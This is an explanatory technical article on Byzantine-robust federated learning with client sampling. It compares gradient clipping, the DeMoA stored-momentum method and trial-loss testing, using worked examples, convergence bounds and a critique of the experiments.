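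That floor is the weaker part of the result. With 20 clients, 5 attackers, p = 0.2, δ = 1/4 and c = 1, it is about 63ζ² under the first theorem, versus 30ζ² for the full-participation predecessor. No method can have a floor below the order of δζ², but both values are far higher, and they grow as p shrinks. The dependence on p is probably an artifact of the proof, since each full-gradient round replaces the previous estimate, so errors due to heterogeneity should not build up. Malinovskii (2026) has since proposed a simplified variant, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP+, with a better bound on this floor in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*.

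### How small must the steps be?

Without compression, the first theorem uses α = 2L, and A is the sum of two terms:

A_good = 352 · (1 + 2cδ) · h / p²

A_bad = 16 · P_bad · (1 + 4F²) / p²

P_bad is the chance that an ordinary round is bad, and c is the constant in the rule's guarantee. The factor h is the chance of a good round times the average number of honest clients in a good round, divided by (1 − δ)s.

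Take the same system, with 4 clients sampled per round and both c and F set to 1. A good round has at most one attacker, which happens with probability 0.751, and it contains 3.375 honest clients on average. This gives h = 0.751 · 3.375/3, or 0.845. The results are

A_good = 352 · 1.5 · 0.845 / 0.04 ≈ 11,157

A_bad = 16 · 0.249 · 5 / 0.04 ≈ 497

The square root of their sum is about 108, so γ can be at most 1/(109L), whereas gradient descent with exact gradients and no attackers can use steps of 1/L. Bad rounds cause little of this difference. A quarter of all ordinary rounds are bad, but the limit would only rise to 1/(107L) if A_bad were zero.

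Most of the reduction arises because the proof of the first theorem allows for clipping to distort honest clients' differences. Setting α to 2L keeps the true difference to at most half the radius, so clipping can raise the expected squared error of an honest difference by at most a factor of 10, which accounts for much of the 352. But when every training example's loss is L-smooth and clients do not compress their vectors, honest differences never exceed half the radius, so clipping cannot distort them and this part of the reduction is unnecessary.

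Malinovsky and colleagues avoid this in another theorem by setting the clipping radius just large enough that no honest client's difference is clipped. Without compression, α = L is enough. The next table compares the limits for the same system. The value for the predecessor assumes batches of one example and the least favourable smoothness constants.

| Method and analysis | α | Step-size limit | Limit if bad rounds cost nothing |
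|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA, all 20 clients every round | no clipping | 1/(17L) | 1/(17L) |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, first theorem | 2L | 1/(109L) | 1/(107L) |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, theorem with intact differences | L | 1/(30L) | 1/(27L) |

Under the better analysis, the permitted step with 4 sampled clients is a little over half as long as with 20. One bad round can then add at most 6.7% of the estimate's length to its error, compared with 2.8% at the first theorem's limit.

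The first theorem's limit depends little on the sample size. If the server samples only one client per ordinary round, that client is an attacker in a quarter of those rounds, but the limit falls only from 1/(109L) to 1/(118L). This is reassuring about small samples, but it also means that averaging over more honest clients hardly raises the limit. Malinovsky and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could improve the dependence on s.

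The frequency of full-gradient rounds matters much more. Both terms of A contain 1/p² because an error lasts for about 1/p rounds, and attackers can point all the errors of that period in the same direction. The recommended p is at most the smaller of s/n and the share of a client's data in one batch, to limit the work that full-gradient rounds add. If a batch holds 1% of the client's data, p is at most 0.01, and the first theorem's limit falls to about 1/(2,160L).

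The value of F can matter just as much. At p = 0.2, the limit is 1/(111L) with F = √2. With the coordinate-wise median and a million parameters, F = √d would lower it to about 1/(20,000L), almost entirely because of bad rounds.

Compression makes the choice of radius harder. To save bandwidth, a client might send a random tenth of the coordinates of its difference, each multiplied by ten so that the vector is right on average. A compressed honest vector can then be up to ten times as long as the original. To leave all such vectors intact, the server needs α = 10L, which also allows attackers' vectors to be ten times as long after clipping in a bad round. At p = 0.2, the limit in that analysis falls from 1/(30L) to 1/(117L), and bad rounds account for 38% of A. In the first theorem, α stays at 2L and the server can shorten some honest vectors, but the limit falls to 1/(535L).

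## What does clipping cost, and how well does it work in experiments?

Malinovsky and colleagues first tested their clipping method on a problem that suits their theorem well. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, on the a9a census dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A small penalty on large parameters gives the loss a single lowest point. There were 15 honest clients and 5 attackers, and every client could use the whole dataset, so honest gradients differed only because clients drew different batches of 32 examples. The server sampled 4 of the 20 clients per round.

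The attackers used shift-back, so they tried to reset the model only when they held a majority of the sample, about once in 31 rounds. Without clipping, the model made no lasting progress from its starting point. With clipping, the gap to the lowest possible loss shrank by a roughly constant factor per round (linear convergence), and the model approached the exact solution, as the theorem predicts when honest clients share the same data.

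The experiment tests clipping but hardly tests robust aggregation. In rounds with four clients, the server averaged the four vectors in pairs and took the coordinate-wise median of the two averages. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the result was a plain average of all four vectors. This did no harm because these attackers misbehaved in only 3% of rounds. If they had misbehaved whenever the server sampled them, they would have corrupted 72% of the samples, and clipping would have been the only defense.

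Malinovsky and colleagues also compared the clipped method with a run in which all 20 clients took part in every round and no clipping was necessary. Sampling converged faster for the same total computation. A round with four clients takes a fifth of the computation of a round with 20, so the sampled version could take many more steps. The comparison doesn't count waiting time, and an operator who mainly needs to limit the number of rounds might see a smaller advantage or none.

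### What happens when the radius is wrong?

The clipping radius is a multiplier α times the distance the model has just moved. The method converged linearly at all three values of α tested (0.1, 1 and 10), though a poor choice slowed it down.

An example in the a9a dataset has at most 14 active features, so the smoothness constant L is about 3.5. The theory sets α to L or 2L. At α = 0.1, the server probably clipped many differences from honest clients, but training still worked.

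The earlier quadratic example, with loss x²/2, starting point 10 and step size 0.1, suggests why. L is 1 there, so any α below 1 shortens every honest difference. The running estimate g then shrinks more slowly than the true gradient, and the model keeps moving too fast. The table assumes no attackers and an exact initial estimate. The correct value of g always equals the model's position.

| α | Model after 4 ordinary rounds | Estimate g | Where the model would settle without full-gradient rounds |
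|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.29 | 8.15 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 6.06 | 9.61 | −90 |

A full-gradient round that comes after four ordinary rounds replaces g before the error does any damage. After 99 ordinary rounds, the average gap when p = 0.01, the model with α = 0.1 has overshot to −53 and its loss is 28 times its starting value. Malinovsky and colleagues acknowledge that too small a radius can noticeably bias the updates. Whether a radius is too small depends on p as well as on L, so the tolerance seen on a9a may not carry over to a system that rarely uses full gradients.

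A radius that is too large instead lets attackers do too much damage in a round where they form the majority. They can change g by up to αγ times its length, which is enough to cancel g completely when α = 10 and γ = 0.1, the largest values on the tuning list. When α = 1 and γ = 0.01, they can change g by at most 1% of its length.

### A momentum version for neural networks

For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues dropped the gradient differences, citing evidence that this kind of variance reduction works poorly in deep learning. They used client momentum instead and proposed a general recipe for adding clipping to almost any Byzantine-robust method:

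1. Each sampled client i sends its usual vector, here its momentum mᵢ.
2. The server subtracts its own previous aggregate g from each vector.
3. It clips each result to the radius λ = α · ‖x_new − x‖.
4. It applies a robust rule to the clipped vectors and adds the output to g.

In one line, the new aggregate is

g_new = g + Agg(clip(mᵢ − g, λ))

where Agg is the robust rule and i runs over the sampled clients. No round needs full gradients or a larger sample.

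Unlike the original method, the recipe lets honest clients repair an old error in g, because they send their whole current momentum and the server moves g towards it. In the quadratic example with α = 2, where honest clients send exact gradients, suppose attackers push g from 10 to 12 when it should be 9. Four honest rounds then bring g back to the correct value.

The disadvantage is that the argument for the radius no longer applies, because one client's momentum may be far from the server's aggregate even after a short step. Suppose g is 0.2 and the four honest clients again have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −3 at x = 1, with a mean of 0. With α = 1 and γ = 0.1, the radius is 0.02. The differences from g are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −3.2, which clipping reduces to 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. Their average is 0.01, so g rises to 0.21 although it should fall. When clipping shortens every vector to the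 same length, only the directions affect the average, so the three similar clients outweigh the one with unusual data. In the original method, all four clients would have sent −0.02 and g would have fallen to 0.18.

Clipping also limits how quickly the aggregate g can change. If αγ is 0.1 and the aggregation rule never lengthens its inputs, g can turn by at most about 6 degrees per round, whether or not the clients are honest. On a loss with one parameter, g could never change sign, so a model that had overshot the minimum could not come back. The original method removes this restriction in full-gradient rounds, but the momentum version has no such rounds.

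If αγ reaches 1 and the server uses a plain coordinate-wise median, a majority of attackers can permanently stop training by sending zeros. They could do the same if the clipping radius were tied to the length of the server's last output.

Malinovsky and colleagues did not prove that this version converges and listed a proof as future work. In his 2026 dissertation, Malinovskii still calls the version a heuristic.

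### The MNIST tests

The neural-network tests used MNIST, with different data on different clients. Again, 5 of the 20 clients were attackers, and the server sampled four clients per round. Besides shift-back, the attackers tried three strategies that they could use in any round: reversing the sign of their updates ("bit flipping"), training on wrong labels, and hiding a small bias in the noise, as in *A Little Is Enough*. The server used either the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, both with bucketing.

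Without clipping, neither rule withstood the shift-back attack. Under all four attacks, training with clipping was about as good as training without it, or better. Malinovsky and colleagues ran these tests partly because they suspected that some attacks might hurt a clipped method more than an unclipped one. The suspicion was reasonable, since *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, reports that clipping gradients at a fixed radius before aggregation helps against some attacks and is useless or harmful against others.

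A system of 20 clients is large enough to show that attacker-majority rounds ruin an unclipped method, but too small to show how client momentum behaves in a large federation. Each client here takes part in one round in five on average, so its momentum is fairly recent. If each round sampled 300 phones out of 10 million, a phone's momentum would be tens of thousands of rounds old.

The small sample also makes the rules harder to compare. If the buckets held two vectors each, as on a9a, the median was again a plain average. The geometric median of two vectors can be any point between them, and the usual algorithm stays at their midpoint if it starts there, so both rules would have given the same result.

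Tuning may also have favored the clipped methods. With three candidate step sizes and three candidate values of α, a clipped method could be tuned over up to nine combinations, and an unclipped one over only three. This can't explain the result under shift-back, where the unclipped method failed outright, but it could explain small advantages under the other attacks. An operator would also have to choose α before knowing the attack, and trial runs might not help because attackers can behave well during them.

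None of the four attacks was designed with clipping in mind. An attacker who knew the clipping rule could send vectors of exactly the permitted length in the most harmful direction. The original method's convergence theorem covers such attackers, but the momentum version has no convergence theorem. The MNIST results under four attacks are therefore much weaker evidence for the momentum version than the a9a results are for the original.

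### Does the error floor really grow as 1/p?

The theorem's error floor for clients with different data is proportional to ζ²/p, so it rises as the resource-intensive full-gradient rounds become rarer. Lowering p from 0.2 to 0.01 multiplies ζ²/p by 20.

The simplified variant in Malinovskii's dissertation, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP+, removes the factor 1/p. The server takes the plain average of the clipped differences in ordinary rounds and applies a robust rule only in full-gradient rounds. A single attacker in the sample can therefore spoil an ordinary round, though clipping limits the harm. When the sample contains no attackers, the plain average avoids the error that a robust rule would introduce. If 1% of clients are attackers and the server samples ten clients, about 90% of samples contain no attackers. That share falls to 28% if 5 of 20 clients are attackers and the server samples four.

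If every client takes part in the full-gradient rounds, this variant's error floor is of order δζ², the best any method can achieve. The proof also allows larger steps when the sample is small, and Malinovskii recommends the variant for that case.

When the server samples one client per ordinary round, the original method and the other method are the same algorithm, because there is only one vector to combine. One proof gives that algorithm a floor that grows as 1/p, but the other gives a floor without this growth, so the factor comes from the first proof rather than the method. The same is likely true for larger samples, but it is unproved.

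### Can a large sample replace full participation?

Malinovsky and colleagues say that the occasional rounds that call for every client can use a large enough sample instead, such as 12 of the 20 clients in the earlier example. Without this option, the method would be of little use to an operator who can never reach all the clients.

In the theorem in Malinovskii's dissertation, the floor gains a term of at least 4ζ²/p, or 20ζ² at p = 0.2, if the larger sample leaves out even one client. The term would be there even without attackers, because the average gradient of a sample differs from the average over all honest clients. The earlier statement of the theorem omitted this term.

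Some error of this kind is unavoidable, but the bound greatly exaggerates it. When 12 of 20 clients are sampled and the tolerance is 45%, the proof allows a squared error of 1.36ζ² from this source in each full-gradient round. If the sample contains nine of the 15 honest clients, the expected squared error of their average is only about 0.05ζ². The proof treats the average of several gradients as no more accurate than a single gradient. The reply is therefore valid for small systems, with a modest loss of accuracy. It does not help a federation of millions, where the required sample still grows with the total number of attackers.

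### Full gradients and large batches

Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs either full gradients or large batches, both of which are inefficient in deep learning. For a client with 3,000 images and batches of 32, a full gradient takes as much work as about 94 batch gradients. An ordinary round takes two batch gradients, one at the new model and one at the old. Making full-gradient rounds rare keeps the average work per round low, but the theorem then holds only for very short steps.

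Malinovskii's dissertation also analyses versions of both methods that never compute a full gradient. In the rounds that would have used one, each honest client computes its gradient on a batch of b′ examples. This adds a term to the error floor that is proportional to

(cδ + h/s_full) · σ²/b′

where h is the honest share of all clients, s_full is the size of the larger sample and c is the constant in the rule's guarantee. With c = 1, δ = 1/4 and all 20 clients taking part, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.04. Sampling more clients would lower only the second number, so an operator who wants a lower floor has to enlarge the batches, and halving the term takes batches twice as large.

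This partly answers the objection, since full gradients are no longer necessary, but accurate training still needs large batches in some rounds. It is also unclear whether gradient differences suit deep networks, which Malinovsky and colleagues doubted when they switched to momentum for MNIST. Operators who train neural networks therefore still have to choose between the proof and rounds that need less computation.

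### Clipping with two kinds of momentum

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that combines clipping with momentum and does have a convergence proof, but it addresses a different problem: withstanding attackers while also providing differential privacy. Differential privacy means adding enough random noise that nobody can tell whether a particular example was in the data. This requires clipping because the noise can hide an example only if the example's influence is limited.

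In the Byz-Clip21-SGD2M method, the server keeps a record for every client. Each honest client computes its momentum, subtracts its copy of the record, clips the difference to a fixed length, adds noise for privacy and sends the result. The server adds a small fraction of what it receives to that client's record. This update acts as a second momentum and averages out the noise. The server then applies a robust rule to all n records.

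The proof bounds the error in nearly every run, which is a stronger kind of guarantee than the bound on average error for Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. An operator usually trains a model only once, and a bound on the average still allows up to one run in ten to have ten times the stated error.

In the method of Islamov and colleagues, every client takes part in every round, and attackers must be a minority of all clients. The clipping does not restrain attackers, who can add a vector of any length to their own records. Without privacy noise, they switch clipping off, and the method becomes the ordinary momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues. With privacy noise, the bound keeps an error term proportional to √δ even if all honest clients have the same data.

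The experiments tested the method on MNIST with 20 honest clients and varying numbers of attackers, who either trained on wrong labels or sent the honest average multiplied by −10. The method matched or beat two other private methods at every privacy level tested. Each method was tried with five step sizes and six clipping lengths, from 1 down to a millionth, so here too the results depend on careful tuning.

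Islamov and colleagues also list α-Norm, a 2025 method that rescales vectors smoothly instead of cutting them off at a fixed length. It provides privacy but no protection against attackers. Islamov and colleagues leave client sampling to future work and mention it as a way to strengthen privacy, not as a source of attacker majorities.

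## Can stored updates from absent clients restore the honest majority?

Clipping limits the damage when attackers dominate a sample. A server can also keep them from dominating the vectors it aggregates by storing the last vector it received from each client and applying its robust rule to all n vectors in every round, including those from clients it did not sample. Attackers who make up 20% of the clients then supply 20% of the inputs, however many of them are in the latest sample.

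Otsuka and colleagues call this delayed momentum aggregation. They presented a first version at NeurIPS 2025 and a revised algorithm, DeMoA, at ICML 2026.

### Five sampled clients out of 25

Suppose 5 of 25 clients are attackers and the server samples five at random. Attackers have a majority in 3.8% of samples. In the earlier quadratic example, with loss x²/2, suppose the model is at x = 1 and the sample contains three attackers. The two honest clients send the correct gradient, 1.0, and the attackers send −50.

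The server also has 20 stored vectors. Eighteen come from honest clients who last took part when x was larger, three at each of the values 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The other two come from absent attackers, and both are −50.

| Rule | Five new vectors only | All 25 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −29.6 | −8.9 |
| Median | −50 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean (m = 2 for five vectors, 5 for all) | −50 | 1.23 |

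With the stored vectors, both robust rules move the model in the right direction, but their output is still slightly wrong for two reasons. Most of the honest vectors are out of date, so they average 1.315 instead of 1.0, and the attackers' five low values pull the output below that average.

### Storage was first a remedy for absent clients

*Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the same kind of storage for devices that drop out. Under its method, MIFA, the server keeps every device's latest update and averages all of them each round. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), a review, describes tests with 100 devices on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which MIFA converged faster than three versions of federated averaging.

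MIFA has no defence against attackers, because it uses a plain average. Storing updates even helps them, because an attacker's vector then counts in every round until the attacker next takes part, instead of only in the rounds it joins.

Some later methods give newer updates more weight. *FedAR* (2024) describes MIFA's equal weighting as biased and cites FedVARP, which favours currently available clients. FedAR's own weights depend on how long each client has been away. This may help when all clients are honest, but it increases the influence of attackers who form a majority of a sample. In the example above, if each new vector counted five times as much as a stored one, attackers would have 38% of the total weight instead of 20%. If each counted more than 16 times as much, attackers would have most of the weight.

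Replacing MIFA's average with a robust rule would solve only part of the problem. Otsuka and colleagues point out that MIFA uses plain gradients, so small biases hidden in the noise could still add up. DeMoA therefore stores momentum instead.

### How DeMoA works

The server keeps a vector mᵢ for each client. One round goes as follows.

1. Each client joins the round independently with probability r and receives the current model.
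2. Each honest client that joined computes a gradient gᵢ on a random batch.
3. The stored vector of a client that joined becomes (1 − αr) · mᵢ + α · gᵢ.
4. The stored vector of an absent client becomes (1 − αr) · mᵢ.
5. The server applies a robust rule to all n stored vectors and moves the model by −γ times the result.

The momentum weight α is between 0 and 1 and corresponds to 1 − β in the earlier momentum formula. Attackers can put any vector in their own entries, but only when the server samples them.

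Ordinary momentum multiplies the old vector by 1 − α whenever it adds α times a new gradient, so the weights add up to one. DeMoA shrinks every client's stored vector in every round, but each client sends a new gradient in only a fraction r of rounds. Each round therefore adds αr times a gradient on average, so the old vector must be multiplied by 1 − αr. If a client's gradient is always h, its stored vector then averages h. With a factor of 1 − α, the average would be only rh, and at r = 0.1 the model would take steps a tenth as long.

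The stored vectors all shrink by the same factor each round, so the server can track that factor separately instead of rewriting millions of vectors. It can also compute the momentum from the gradients it receives, so clients don't need to store anything between the rounds they take part in.

### Why not leave old vectors unchanged?

In the 2025 version, a sampled client's vector became (1 − α) · mᵢ + α · gᵢ, and an absent client's vector stayed as it was. Otsuka and colleagues later argued that reusing old gradients acts as a hidden form of momentum, which slows convergence when the clients also use momentum. They proposed a correction adapted from OrMo, a method for asynchronous training.

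The correction cannot remove this effect on average, because both updates give the same expected new vector, (1 − αr) · mᵢ + αr · h, where h is the client's current gradient. With many honest clients and a plain average, the model would therefore follow the same path under either update.

The two versions differ in how much the honest vectors scatter, which matters because a robust rule's permitted error grows with that scatter. If a client's gradient stays at h and its noise has variance σ², the long-run variance of its stored vector is

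- ασ² / (2 − α) if the server leaves absent clients' vectors unchanged
- α(σ² + (1 − r)‖h‖²) / (2 − αr) in DeMoA

The next table gives both for r = 0.1.

| α | Vectors left unchanged | DeMoA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 0.53σ² + 0.47‖h‖² |
| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 0.26σ² + 0.23‖h‖² |
| 0.1 | 0.053σ² | 0.050σ² + 0.045‖h‖² |

DeMoA averages gradients from more visits, which lowers the noise, though hardly at all when α is small. It also adds variance, because a stored vector is longest just after a visit and then shrinks until the next one. Overall, DeMoA has the lower variance only if ‖h‖² is below ασ²/(2 − α), regardless of r. At α = 1, the gradient must be shorter than its typical noise. That is plausible late in training when clients hold similar data, but less so when their data differ and their individual gradients stay long.

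The comparison assumes that gradients don't change between visits. When they do, the vectors that stay unchanged also differ in how outdated they are, which favours DeMoA.

### Old gradients slow training

Suppose the quadratic example has many clients, all honest, and the server averages their stored vectors with α = 1 and γ = 0.1. With fresh gradients, x shrinks tenfold in about 22 rounds. With stored gradients, this takes about 21 rounds at r = 0.2, so storage does not slow training. It takes 44 rounds at r = 0.1 and about 460 at r = 0.01. The model also overshoots the minimum and swings back, because the server keeps moving x in a direction that was correct some rounds earlier.

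With a smaller α, the stored vectors retain information from further back. They cover about the last 1/(αr) rounds, which is 100 rounds when α and r are both 0.1.

### The convergence theorem

Otsuka and colleagues proved that, leaving out constants, DeMoA's average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

cδζ² + √(C₁ · (σ² + (1 − r)ζ²) / ((n − b)rT)) + √(C₂ · cδσ² / (rT)) + C₃ / (rT)

Here δ and c have the same meaning as before, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the starting loss and other quantities that do not grow with T.

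In every term after the first, T is multiplied by r. The product rT is the average number of times each client takes part, so a server that samples half as many clients per round needs roughly twice as many rounds, and the clients' total work stays about the same.

The first term is the error floor. It has order δζ², which no method can avoid, but it doesn't grow as participation falls and contains no gradient noise. Allouah and colleagues had left open whether any method could remove noise from the floor when the server samples clients. DeMoA does so if clients return often enough. The floor is zero if all honest clients have the same data or if one model can fit everyone's data.

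With its constant, the floor is 60cδζ². For 20 clients, 5 of them attackers, and c = 1, this is 15ζ², compared with about 63ζ² in the first theorem for the clipping method. One step of the proof uses a factor of 3 where the preceding lemma gives 6, so the constant may be twice as large. The floor would then be 30ζ², still below the value for clipping.

The 2025 version had a weaker result, with a floor of order δζ²/r and a proof that assumed a fixed limit on the length of every gradient. Otsuka and colleagues also included a theorem that the factor 1/r was unavoidable when clients join independently. The later result contradicts that theorem, and a simple procedure also shows that the theorem can't hold for long runs. The server could keep the model fixed until it has received an update from every client, then aggregate the updates and take a step. This would be full participation spread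 over many rounds, with a floor that does not depend on r. With 25 clients and r = 0.1, each step would take about 37 rounds, whereas DeMoA moves the model in every round.

### The first round

The proof assumes that every client sends a gradient in the first round. *FedAR* calls the same requirement in MIFA unrealistic. If the server filled the missing entries with zeros instead, a median would stay at or near zero until about half of the clients had taken part. Reaching that point takes seven rounds at r = 0.1 but much longer when participation is low.

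The server could also aggregate vectors from only the clients it has heard from so far. Suppose 20% of a large population are attackers and five new clients report each round. Without storage, attackers form a majority in 5.8% of rounds, so a long run will almost certainly include such a round. With storage, the chance that they ever form a majority of all clients heard from so far is at most about 7%, and most of that risk comes from the first round. If the server collected vectors for ten rounds before taking its first step, the chance would fall below 1 in 10,000. The convergence theorem does not cover starting this way, but the operator would not need a full first round.

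### How many attackers does the theorem allow?

Far fewer than the experiments use. In the simplest case, without gradient noise or differences between clients, Otsuka and colleagues set α = 1 and require

δ < 1 / (60c(1 − r))

With the paper's example value of c = 10, the limit is 0.17% when participation is very low and 0.19% at r = 0.1. A federation would need more than 540 clients for the theorem to hold with a single attacker. In the experiments, 20% of clients are attackers, which is over a hundred times the limit.

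Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because it stays constant as participation falls towards zero, but it does so at a very low level. With c = 1, it would still be only 1.9% at r = 0.1.

The condition is needed because the shrinking spreads out the stored vectors. Even if all honest clients have the same gradient h, their stored vectors differ because some clients took part more recently than others. The robust rule may then make a squared error proportional to cδ‖h‖², and the proof requires this error to be smaller than ‖h‖². Otherwise the model might not make progress.

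This scatter is also proportional to α, so a smaller α allows more attackers. In the theorem, α depends on the step size γ (α is about 9.5Lγ/r), and the proof in the appendix uses this to turn the condition on attackers into a limit on γ. If the disagreement among honest clients doesn't grow with the overall gradient, the theorem then allows any share of attackers that the robust rule can tolerate, provided γ is small enough.

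DeMoA's guarantee covers the attacker shares used in the experiments, but only at step sizes that would make training very slow. For 25 clients, 5 attackers, r = 0.1 and c = 10, the step size γ can be at most about 1/(10,300L). With c = 1, the limit is about 1/(1,110L). In the earlier clipping example, which has 20 clients, including 5 attackers, and an average of 4 taking part, DeMoA's limit is about 1/(620L), compared with 1/(109L) for the clipping method.

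If disagreement does grow with the gradient, by the factor B² introduced earlier, shorter steps are not enough, and the attackers' share must stay below 1/(60cB²), or 1.7% when B and c are both 1. No method could tolerate a share above one third in that case. Otsuka and colleagues correctly describe the two limits as equal up to a constant factor, which is about 20 here.

### The experiments

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with r = 0.5, and ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.1. In both experiments, 20% of the clients were attackers. The main text gives 20 clients for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, but the table of settings in the 2025 version lists 25 clients for MNIST, 5 of them attackers.

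The attackers reversed the sign of their updates, trained on wrong labels, hid a small bias in the noise, sent a vector opposing the honest average, or copied one honest client. The server used the coordinate-wise median, Krum, the geometric median or centered clipping, with the plain average for comparison. The baselines for DeMoA were federated averaging with one local step, a version with client momentum (FedCM), and the momentum version of centered clipping, all using the same aggregation rules. Each configuration ran with three random seeds.

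With centered clipping as the aggregation rule, DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. The method of Malinovsky and colleagues was stable but less accurate when clients held similar data. When clients held different data, its results varied widely between seeds and some runs failed completely. Otsuka and colleagues report these results only as curves, so the size of DeMoA's advantage is hard to state precisely.

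Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the clipped method's lower accuracy, since Otsuka and colleagues tried nine settings for it and only three for DeMoA. The clipped method also had the highest loss when there were no attackers. This suggests that clipping momentum reduces accuracy, as we would expect from the earlier example with one unusual client. The comparison does not include the original clipping method with gradient differences.

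DeMoA also beat FedCM when there were no attackers. This surprised Otsuka and colleagues, who suggest that stored momentum reduces the drift caused by differences in the clients' data. Part of the advantage may simply come from averaging more vectors, which makes DeMoA's steps less noisy. With 20 clients and r = 0.1, DeMoA averages 20 vectors per round, while FedCM averages about two.

### Where DeMoA did poorly

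With some aggregation rules, DeMoA performed badly under attack. Otsuka and colleagues say this happens when the combination of participation rate and attacker share exceeds what the rule can tolerate.

The plain average is an obvious case, and Krum may be another. In the 2025 settings, whenever clients held different data, the server averaged their vectors in pairs before applying the rule. With 20 clients this leaves 10 averages, and four attackers can corrupt four of them. Krum would need at least 11 averages to tolerate that. With 10 clients and two attackers, it would need seven averages and have only five. With 25 clients and five attackers, it would have 13 averages, the minimum it needs.

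The participation rate doesn't affect these numbers, because the rule always receives all n vectors. It can matter only by making the honest vectors more scattered, and the experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of the choice of rule.

### When did the other methods lose their honest majority?

Federated averaging and FedCM collapsed in the first epoch on CIFAR-10 and by the fourth on MNIST. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to rounds in which attackers outnumbered honest clients. The earlier formula for clients that join independently gives the chance of such a round.

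| Clients | Attackers | r | Attacker-majority rounds | Rounds until the chance of at least one reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 8.6% | 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.1 | 7.4% | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13% | 538 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1,523 |

An attacker majority in the first epoch is almost inevitable at r = 0.1 but should be rare at r = 0.5. The MNIST runs in the 2025 version lasted 300 rounds, with 30 rounds per epoch. Over four epochs, the chance of at least one attacker majority is 14% with 20 clients and 5% with 25. The early collapse on MNIST was therefore partly bad luck, and both methods might have survived all 300 rounds with another set of seeds.

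It is also unclear how much harm the bad rounds did. The MNIST curves for the two methods end at epoch 3, where the first attacker majority occurs, so they don't show whether accuracy would have recovered. None of the five attacks is designed to reset the model. Testing one that is, such as shift-back, would have shown more clearly what storage prevents.

In the CIFAR-10 setting, with 10 clients and r = 0.1, 35% of rounds have no participating clients. A method without storage has nothing to aggregate in those rounds, while DeMoA can still take a step using stored vectors.

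### Can a server remember millions of clients?

The method is least suited to phones, although a phone keyboard is the usual example of federated learning. *New federated learning algorithm enables private, robust, and fast AI development*, the announcement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where Otsuka works, also uses that example.

One difficulty is that the server must store a vector for every client. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each vector takes about 45 megabytes. The total is 1.1 gigabytes for 25 clients and 450 terabytes for 10 million phones. Otsuka and colleagues note that DeMoA needs no more memory than full participation, but in a large federation the server samples clients because full participation is impractical.

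A bigger difficulty is that most phones would have no useful stored update. If a server samples 300 of 10 million phones per round, 86% of them never take part in the first 5,000 rounds, and most of the others take part once. For a phone that takes part once, the stored momentum is a single noisy gradient, possibly thousands of rounds old. Training would have to run for more than three million rounds for each phone to take part 100 times. The theorem still applies, but its bound falls so slowly that it guarantees almost nothing in a run of normal length.

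In the experiments, by contrast, each client takes part in about 150 of the 300 rounds at r = 0.5. Storing updates is therefore most promising for a federation of tens or hundreds of long-lived clients that cannot all respond in every round.

### Clients that come and go at different rates

DeMoA assumes that all clients take part equally often. If client i joins with probability rᵢ but the server shrinks its vector according to r, the vector is on average rᵢ/r times the client's gradient. A phone that is available half as often as the others therefore has half as much influence when the server averages the vectors. MIFA avoids this bias because it keeps each client's latest update at full length, however old it is. The server could correct DeMoA by using each client's own rᵢ, but it would have to estimate these rates, and they may change with the time of day. Otsuka and colleagues leave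 other ways of selecting clients to future work.

The server must also recognise each client when it returns. If an attacker can come back under a new name, every visit adds another vector to storage, and the attackers' share of the stored vectors grows throughout training. Deleting vectors from clients that have been absent for a long time would limit this, but it would also delete those of honest clients who rarely connect.

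### An attack on the storage itself

None of the tested attacks exploits the age of stored vectors. In the example with 25 clients, five attackers who sent −50 moved the median to 1.2, when the correct gradient was 1.0. If they had instead sent 1.6, the same as the three most outdated honest vectors, the median would have been 1.4 and the error twice as large.

This attack would be hard for the server to detect, because every value it receives is one that an honest client has also sent. By repeating old gradients, the attackers make the server move the model further in a direction that used to be right, which worsens the overshooting that storage already causes. The convergence theorem covers every attack, including this one, if the step size is small enough. Nobody has yet tested how much damage this attack does at the larger step sizes used in practice.

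## Can the server test each update instead of relying on an honest majority?

Storing updates from absent clients still requires most of the population to be honest. A server with some trusted data does not need this, because it can test each update's effect on the model. No rule can tell an attacker majority from an honest one using the updates alone, but a few trusted examples may show which of two opposing groups lowers the loss. The server can also reject every update in a round and leave the model unchanged, whereas a median always produces an update.

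The basic test computes, for each update gᵢ,

θᵢ = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γgᵢ)

where f̂, the trial loss, is the loss on the trusted data. If θᵢ is positive, the update helps.

Suppose four of five sampled clients are attackers. The true loss is x²/2, the model is at x = 1 and γ = 0.1. The trusted data are slightly unrepresentative, so the trial loss is (x − 0.2)²/2, which is 0.32 at the current model. Three attackers try to damage the model, while the fourth sends a nearly useless update that passes the test.

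| Client | Vector sent | Model after this update alone | Trial loss | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.9 | 0.245 | 90% |
| Three attackers | −50 each | 6 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Fourth attacker | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.312 | 10% |

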